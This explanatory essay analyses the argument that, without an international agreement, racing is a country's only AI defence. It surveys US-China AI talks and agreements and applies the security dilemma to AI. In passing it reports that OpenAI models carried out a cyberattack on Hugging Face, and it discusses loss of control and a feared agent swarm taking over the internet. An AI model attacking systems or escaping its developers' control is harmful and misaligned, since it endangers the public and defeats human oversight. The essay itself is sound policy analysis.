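# Without an international agreement, is speed a country's only defence in AI development?

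## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and no treaty limits how fast either may develop them. Many American officials and executives conclude that their country cannot safely slow down. The strongest form of this view, the speed argument, is that without a binding international agreement, a country's only security defence is to develop AI faster than its rivals.

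US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to making this argument on 20 November 2026. He had just returned from President Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the two had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI. CNBC asked him how Washington could work with Beijing on that and still win the technology race. According to Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times, Bessent answered that these were separate matters. He said that foreign models, most of them Chinese, were multiplying and dangerous, and that the best American defence was "for our labs to continue at the frontier". He also called the labs "our shield against SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

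Bessent supported this by claiming that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong as stated. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, one of the American labs in his shield, carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model can drop off the frontier within months as more capable ones are released. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains.

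Politicians use these words loosely, so two of them can debate "super intelligence" while meaning different things. When Trump or Bessent speaks of a "super intelligence" race, he means competition in AI generally, including products already on sale. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, describes it as AI that is smarter than any human and can operate independently beyond human control, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. His definition includes the danger itself.

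The danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The Hugging Face attack is the case people now cite. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one executive's worry, not a measurement, but he sees unreleased models.

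A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into wide use with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Only some versions of the speed argument depend on this idea.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Rivals will not slow down.
2. Falling behind them is dangerous.
3. No agreement binds them to slow down.
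4. Nothing but speed protects a country from that danger.

So a country must not slow its AI development.

House Speaker Mike Johnson relied on premise 1 when he opposed a moratorium in September 2026, saying "China will overlap us" (quoted in WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Most of the recent rhetoric for premise 2 has come from Bessent. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he had gone further, saying there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

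Premise 3 is the easiest to grant. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI, which Bessent described in New York in November. It includes exchanges on testing models and communication about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Hardly anyone defends premise 4 at length. Writers tend to assume it when they move from calling speed "the best defence" to calling it the only one. But the argument needs it, because premises 1 to 3 support only the weaker claim that "we cannot slow alone". If rivals press on, nothing binds them and falling behind is dangerous, then slowing is risky, and a government should hesitate before it slows by itself. It might still be able to address that risk in other ways, such as denying its rivals the chips on which AI models run, guarding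 its labs against theft, or repairing the weak points in its power grid and hospitals before anyone attacks them. Premise 4 rules out all of these as defences. Someone can consistently believe that the United States should not slow alone and that speed is a fairly small part of its protection.

Bessent's conduct fits the weaker claim. In the same CNBC interview, he counted on restrictions on chip sales to China and limits on the remote use of advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened both four days earlier, with rules that cover even overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such measures protect an American lead by slowing China down, without requiring any American lab to work faster.

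The step from "slowing" to "falling behind" also deserves a second look, because it depends on how large the lead is. Suppose a country is *L* months ahead of a rival, both have been moving at the same pace, and the leader drops to a fraction *r* of that pace for *T* months. Its remaining lead is then

*L* − (1 − *r*)*T*.

If a country with a 12-month lead slows to four-fifths of its old pace for two years, its lead shrinks by 4.8 months, to about seven. It would take five years at that pace to lose the lead altogether. A country with a three-month lead would lose it after 15 months at the same pace. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's, though it might if the rival progresses partly by copying. But they show why "we must not slow" is too coarse a conclusion, because someone has to estimate how much a country can slow, and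 for how long.

Even together, the four premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Speed could be the only protection against China and still be a bad choice, if it raised the chance of a country losing control of its own systems by more than it lowered the danger from Chinese ones. The argument also has to assume that racing is the smaller danger. Racing here means setting the pace of development mainly to beat a rival, and accepting less caution as a result. A person can reject this assumption and still consider China a serious competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected it in September when he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", the Associated Press reported.

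### What a country would be slowing

"Slowing AI" covers at least four different acts, and the speed argument bears on them unequally.

Slowing research means putting less effort into finding better methods, or letting AI systems do less of that work themselves. Slowing training means running the vast computations that produce new models less often, at a smaller scale, or later. Either one holds back what a country's labs can do and so reduces any lead they have. MeriTalk quotes Amodei proposing this kind of slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

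Delaying the release of a finished model, by contrast, hardly changes the country's technical lead. The lab loses revenue while customers wait, but it can still study the model, and the government can perhaps use it. If Bessent's shield is taken literally, though, a long delay could weaken it, because a bank or a water company cannot defend itself with a model it is not allowed to use.

Regulation sets conditions on any of these activities, and some rules cause far more delay than others. Amodei also proposed that labs take in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, which need not cause much delay. By contrast, the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

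American politicians often combine the argument against pausing AI development with the argument against regulating it, though evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Johnson rejected a moratorium, then said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz separates the two. He has said that there should be rules and guardrails, but has described slowing AI development as an "impossible endeavor". That is a claim about feasibility, and if it is true, no security argument against slowing is needed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, departed further from the speed argument than either of them. In a post quoted by WYSO, he told the labs that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to slow down, and that they should "stop pretending you need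 anyone else's permission". That is hard to reconcile with a belief that speed is the country's only defence.

### The main versions

The argument is older than the current generation of AI models. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that without action the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the commission's warning that delay would leave a later generation to face "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". That passage is about adoption, meaning how quickly the US government puts AI to use. A country can adopt AI quickly without racing to build the most powerful model, and vice versa.

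Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought a few months might decide who held it. He thought an early treaty on safety "fanciful", since in a close race each side would be too tempted to break out of it. So far this is the speed argument with a decisive strategic advantage in premise 2. But Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead so that American labs could take time over safety at the most dangerous stage, and so that Washington could offer Beijing a deal once the outcome was clear. He also put great weight on securing the labs against espionage. On his account, a country builds up a lead partly so that it can slow down later, which is hard to reconcile with the unqualified conclusion that it must not slow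 down.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission used "AGI" to mean systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, a much more demanding standard than the usual one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, had the broader goal of winning a race for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan called for lighter regulation and quicker permits for data centres, but it also called for export controls and government evaluation of frontier models for security risks, so it did not rely on speed alone.

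Trump gives the shortest version of the argument. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026 in response to calls for a slowdown, adding that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Before a summit with Xi later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence (SI) "may be too super". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd reported. Trump had softened on rules but kept the claim about winning, and the two are compatible if the rules don't slow development.

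Trump and Bessent describe falling behind differently. Trump describes a contest with a finish line, where coming second is worth little. Bessent's shield gets better or worse by degrees, so a country slightly behind might still defend itself fairly well, especially if it had used its models to strengthen its own networks. Trump's picture makes a far stronger case for putting speed above everything else, but only if the winner could dominate everyone else, and "whoever wins, wins" is no evidence that it could.

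A Canadian member of parliament raised the problem from a smaller country's position, in a question to committee witnesses that appears on openparliament.ca. The member asked whether adversaries would carry on "while we just watch and hope" if Canada restricted AI development and signed treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stayed out. The member feared that Canada would then lack the tools to defend itself, and asked whether it could use AI models against those of rogue states. This improves on premise 3, since an agreement can bind many countries without binding the ones that matter. It is weaker support for premise 4, because the member wanted defensive tools, which a country may be able to build or buy without coming first.

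Companies also make the argument, and critics doubt their motives. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, published before Trump's second term, accused technology firms of using fear of China to block regulation. Its main example was Meta, which it said had spent over $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Sacks is similarly suspicious of the labs that now ask for a slower pace, pointing to the product liability they would face after a damaging cyberattack. Both suspicions may be justified, and they are a reason to check the premises independently of the people who advance them, but they don't show that any premise is false.

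### The opposing view

Opponents of the speed argument mostly accept that no agreement binds China or the United States today, but they argue that governments can change this, and that what each country does in the meantime affects whether they succeed. If the United States speeds up for fear of China, China has more reason to speed up too, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. The lack of an agreement, which was supposed to justify the race, is then partly a result of it. On this view, a government that has not seriously tried to negotiate cannot cite the lack of a treaty as its reason for racing. Sanders has asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Altman, who runs one of the companies in the race, has said that the labs need the government's help with international coordination.

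Bessent agrees that racing affects the chance of an agreement, but he thinks it helps. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A month later he said that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The talks did begin while the United States led, but that timing fits equally well with both governments having grown nervous about what the models could do. And if a lead does make a rival willing to negotiate, the leader must at some point be willing to trade some of that lead for a commitment, which a government that regards speed as its only defence could never do.

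## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

The American and Chinese governments have made each other several promises about AI since 2024. Premise 3 is only that no agreement binds the rivals to slow down, so it can still be true if each promise is either not legally binding or about something other than the pace of development, such as who decides to fire a weapon. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it, but a statement after a summit is a political promise that a later government can drop without breaking any law.

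### From Geneva to Beijing

The Chinese and U.S. governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed its risks and global governance. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) credits that meeting with making AI a standing item on the two governments' agenda. This seems to overstate its effect, since the next formal round apparently came more than two years later.

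In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* and the White House's account of the meeting. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, which would be hard to check because satellites cannot see what software runs in a command centre. The promise also required little of either government, as neither had said it wanted machines to make that decision. It does not limit how fast either country can train new models.

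When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both sides were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs could misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The summit also set up a board to negotiate trade in "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as excluding AI and advanced chips from the board's negotiations.

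Trade negotiators are handling the AI talks between the US and China. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. This gives AI a regular place on senior officials' agenda, but in a forum built for tariffs and investment, where a trade dispute could delay the AI talks.

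### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises a fact sheet that the White House released late on the last day. According to the fact sheet, the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

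Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, announced the same two results but used "AI" throughout, although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Three days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The difference in name matters little, because in both accounts the governments agree to exchange views and keep a line of communication open. Neither account includes a limit on what either country may build, or how quickly.

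The incident channel is the most practical of these results, but the governments have left most of it undefined. Berkowitz noted it was unclear which incidents would call for its use, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely reason to use it was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to use it only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

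Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. This may be the larger obstacle, since a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. If the channel works, it could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. That would be some protection, but the channel does not require any lab to slow down. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which did not limit any weapons either.

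A proposal from before the summit shows how much the governments left out. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, asked for five results:

- an emergency line for AI safety
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on pacing, meaning steps to moderate the speed of development
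- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control

The summit delivered the emergency line. It also set a date for further talks, but gave them no stated mandate to discuss pace.

The idea of defining a genuine threat had come from the Chinese side. In a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV called for separating such threats from "merely technological competition" and asked Washington to show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. According to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress, the American side had suggested asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. China had also proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause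 serious harm. Depending on the rules, this could have come closer to limiting development than anything the two governments later announced.

### Shenzhen and after

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States next expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was one side's expectation, and sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. Bessent had earlier suggested that later talks could cover protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

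In his CNBC interview, Bessent gave two versions of the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi had reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second, The Straits Times reported, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but an army could satisfy the second by having a general approve an operation and leaving every later choice to machines.

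VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz found that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention specific limits on military systems. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

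The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it has a weaker basis, since the public knows of it mainly through one American official. It may also be harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in form only. The United States is expanding in the same area. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

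Trump's "joint guardrails" are even less definite. He told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He gave no example of a rule he would accept.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place; it may have been postponed. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but that report is the only source for the date. By early December neither government appears to have published an account of the session, and they have announced no result from it that could change the record.

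Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for it. One possible topic is what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should discuss this next. A shared release standard would be the first commitment from this series of meetings to affect AI companies' schedules, though it could delay releases without slowing the research behind them.

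### Have both governments refused to slow down?

The United States has explicitly rejected both a pause and global regulation. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

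The evidence for a Chinese refusal is thinner and rests largely on Trump's claim that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. Xi said in Washington that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. In that remark he neither offered a slowdown nor ruled one out. Beijing may well be as unwilling as Trump claims, but a rival's account of its position is poor proof, especially when the rival uses it to justify his own policy.

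Bessent justifies his refusal with a prediction about China, so it is unclear what Washington would do if the prediction proved wrong, as the Center for American Progress has pointed out. If Beijing showed that it was willing to cooperate, Washington might reconsider, or it might find another reason to press on. There is no public record of either government testing the other with a concrete offer to slow down.

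Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the current relationship between the United States and China allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The later Shenzhen meeting fits his estimate fairly well, since its one new promise was never put in writing. But his judgement is about current relations, so it is a weaker guide to what the two governments might accept after a serious accident. He still thinks the talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

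### Agreements among more countries

The United States and China have also signed wider declarations. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but accepted no legal duties. Later summits have been less united. China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. It signed the Paris declaration in 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration.

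The one promise about AI development itself at the Seoul summit came from 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. They pledged to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no government agreed to enforce them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month, but China has not. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national defence. It would not stop the two countries from racing to develop AI, even if both ratified it.

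In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In 2025 it created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a global dialogue for governments to discuss it. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later he presented G20 ministers with the "Carolina Principles", which would limit new regulation to novel problems.

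China, by contrast, wants the UN to have a central role. It has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched with a speech on open technology and keeping AI "secure and controllable". In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Both powers declined to endorse voluntary principles on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026. China has since joined the Netherlands in backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. These proposals would give more countries a say over AI, but they are not meant to slow the two leading countries.

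The table below sorts the main commitments by what they cover. The last column contains no government commitments, only the companies' promise from Seoul.

| Commitment | Form | Communication | Conduct | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi nuclear statement, November 2024 | Published summit account, not binding | None | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Separate American and Chinese texts, not binding | AI dialogue and incident channel | None | None |
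| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account, not binding | None | A human takes part in major military operations | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed declaration, not binding | Joint study of risks | General principles of safe use | None |
| Seoul company pledges, 2024 | Voluntary | Companies publish their safety frameworks | Companies assess and reduce severe risks | Companies stop if they cannot keep risks below their own thresholds |
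| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Reports between parties | AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None |
| UN panel and global dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly resolution, not binding on AI policy | Scientific reports and meetings | None | None |

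## What is the security dilemma, and does AI fit it?

Bessent says the United States can't pause because China won't, and a Chinese official could say the same about the United States. Scholars of international relations have studied this pattern since the early Cold War, when the political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they "prepare for the worst", which gives the first group more to fear. Herz thought the standoff between two nuclear-armed blocs was an extreme case of a dilemma as old as human society.

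In the usual definition, from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. This is less of a problem inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe.

Jervis illustrates the process with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain was an island that depended on trade, so it kept a large navy to protect its shipping. The same ships could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. Germany then started building a powerful fleet. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that if this fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Britain therefore had a reason to build more ships, and Germany could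 take those ships as proof that its fears were justified.

Jervis thought the British were partly right, because Germany's navy was directed against them, but that they often overlooked how their own navy looked from Germany. He found the same oversight in US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Acheson said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. A government that reasons this way will treat every objection to its weapons as an admission of aggressive intent.

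### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that the offence-defence balance partly explains why the dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others. The balance covers two separate questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether it is better in a crisis to strike first or to wait, which matters most for whether the crisis turns into a war.

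An example with invented numbers shows why cost matters. Suppose one country adds $100 million of forces, and its neighbour needs *k* dollars to offset each of those dollars. The neighbour adds 100*k* million. If those forces look just as threatening to the first country, it responds with 100*k*² million, and so on. When *k* is 0.5, the additions run 100, 50, 25, and the combined total levels off near $200 million. When *k* is 1.2, they run 100, 120, 144, and keep growing. Jervis made the same argument without numbers, reasoning that if defence is cheaper than attack, each reaction is smaller than the last and the two sides reach a stable level.

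Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A tank division, unlike a fortress, can be used to invade as well as to defend. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other and will get some warning when another state prepares to attack. Combining the two variables gives four worlds, and Jervis's advice to a state that only wants to be safe is different in each.

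| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous. The state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and react quickly, and it may be tempted to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. The state can keep modest forces, respond slowly and avoid assuming that a rival's purchases are hostile. |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. The state should buy defensive systems and watch for offensive ones. If attack is far stronger, it may need offensive weapons too. | Doubly stable. The state can rely on defences, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build. |

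Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, largely because its leaders expected attack to bring quick victories, when in fact trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis wrote that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for enemy territory. A mistaken belief about technology can therefore be enough to produce the most dangerous world.

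States can also move from one world to another by choosing different weapons. Jervis's example was submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In the 1970s, these were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were of little use against other submarines, but they could destroy cities in retaliation. If both superpowers relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to strike back.

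### Can anyone tell offensive AI from defensive AI?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was early in applying the theory to AI. Meserole pointed to two uncertainties. Militaries do not know how a rival will use AI, just as the great powers of the 1930s understood aircraft and mechanised artillery but not what Germany would do with them in Poland and France. They also do not know how powerful AI will become. Meserole argued that either uncertainty alone would make the dilemma worse.

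Meserole recommended fairly free trade in AI applications, export restrictions on the hardware that produces them, and channels through which the two governments could share information. His expectation that quantum computers and brain-like chips would be central has not held up well. His policy advice has held up better, though Washington has gone much further with the restrictions than with the channels. He also warned that a complete split between the two economies would leave each country guessing more about what the other's technology can do, because markets reveal some of that information.

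A rival's AI is hard to measure from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was behind.

Inspection is also difficult because the same AI often serves both civilian and military purposes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to make the two visibly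 different, for example by using distinct hardware for military systems. This resembles Jervis's point about submarines, in that governments could make AI easier to interpret if they chose to.

But Jervis distinguished between offence and defence, not between military and civilian. A military system can be purely defensive, like one that shoots down incoming missiles, and a civilian product can help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find weaknesses in software, because they help defenders repair those weaknesses and criminals exploit them. Even if every military model were labelled as military, a rival would still have to guess how its owner meant to use it.

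Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, partly disagree with this pessimistic view. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to detect because, with current methods, it would need the very largest data centres and identifiable AI chips. An inspector would also be less likely to come across unrelated secrets, since superintelligence does not exist yet and no economy depends on it. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

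Katzke and Futerman's argument has another weakness. Companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, so a rival may not be able to tell a project's purpose from its size alone. Even if the rival were certain that a project was meant to build superintelligence, it would not know whether the owner wanted protection or conquest. The claim, if it holds, therefore supports an agreement that nobody builds such a system more than it supports letting peaceful states build one in a recognisably defensive form.

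### Does AI favour attack or defence?

People who say that AI favours attackers may mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including that attacks become more tempting, more damaging or easier. These need not change together. For example, AI could make intrusions easier while better backups make each one less harmful. The paper questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead, and suggests asking what moves the balance towards defence instead. This seems right for policy, though a government deciding how worried to be still needs some estimate of where the balance stands.

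The balance may also change as both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that further investment by both sides in cyber conflict tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low, and the defender when it is high.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average there are 100*p*(1 − *p*) of these. If both sides find a tenth of the flaws, the attacker has nine to use. That rises to 25 if both find half, and falls back to nine if both find nine-tenths.

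If the worst stretch lies in the middle, an advocate of speed can reasonably argue that a country may want its defenders to get through it quickly. But the defenders have to find and repair flaws quickly, which a lab does not achieve just by training a stronger model. The calculation also assumes that repairs are immediate and that nobody writes new flawed software in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that defenders have to spend the money. Leading technology companies probably will, but the paper is concerned with organisations that lag behind them.

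Some technologies may favour attack at any level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military scenarios, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It suggests that biology could be similar, since even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If so, having the best model would offer poor protection against a biological attack. The threat may come mainly from small groups, as James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. In that case, it would be a common threat to the United States and China rather than another reason for them to fear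 each other.

Nuclear weapons seem to have the opposite effect. No defence can reliably stop a nuclear attack, but Jervis treated this as equivalent to a defensive advantage because the attacker would be destroyed in return. Fearon thinks even AGI would not change this, since a country could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks to protect its ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that other analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. They add that such fears, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to use force in a crisis, much as false beliefs about attack did in 1914.

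So AI belongs mostly in the top row of Jervis's table, where rivals cannot easily tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Its column depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage. That probably varies by field, so this evidence doesn't support calling AI as a whole "offence-dominant". Offence may have the advantage in cyber conflict for now, but that could shift to defence if defenders invest enough. The outlook for defence looks worse in biology, while nuclear deterrence still looks fairly stable.

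### Fear or ambition?

The argument so far assumes that both sides mainly want safety. If one of them wants to expand, the right policy may be the opposite. Jervis set out these two possibilities in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. An MIT OpenCourseWare course handout calls them the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both, a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply, but the mistakes are opposite.

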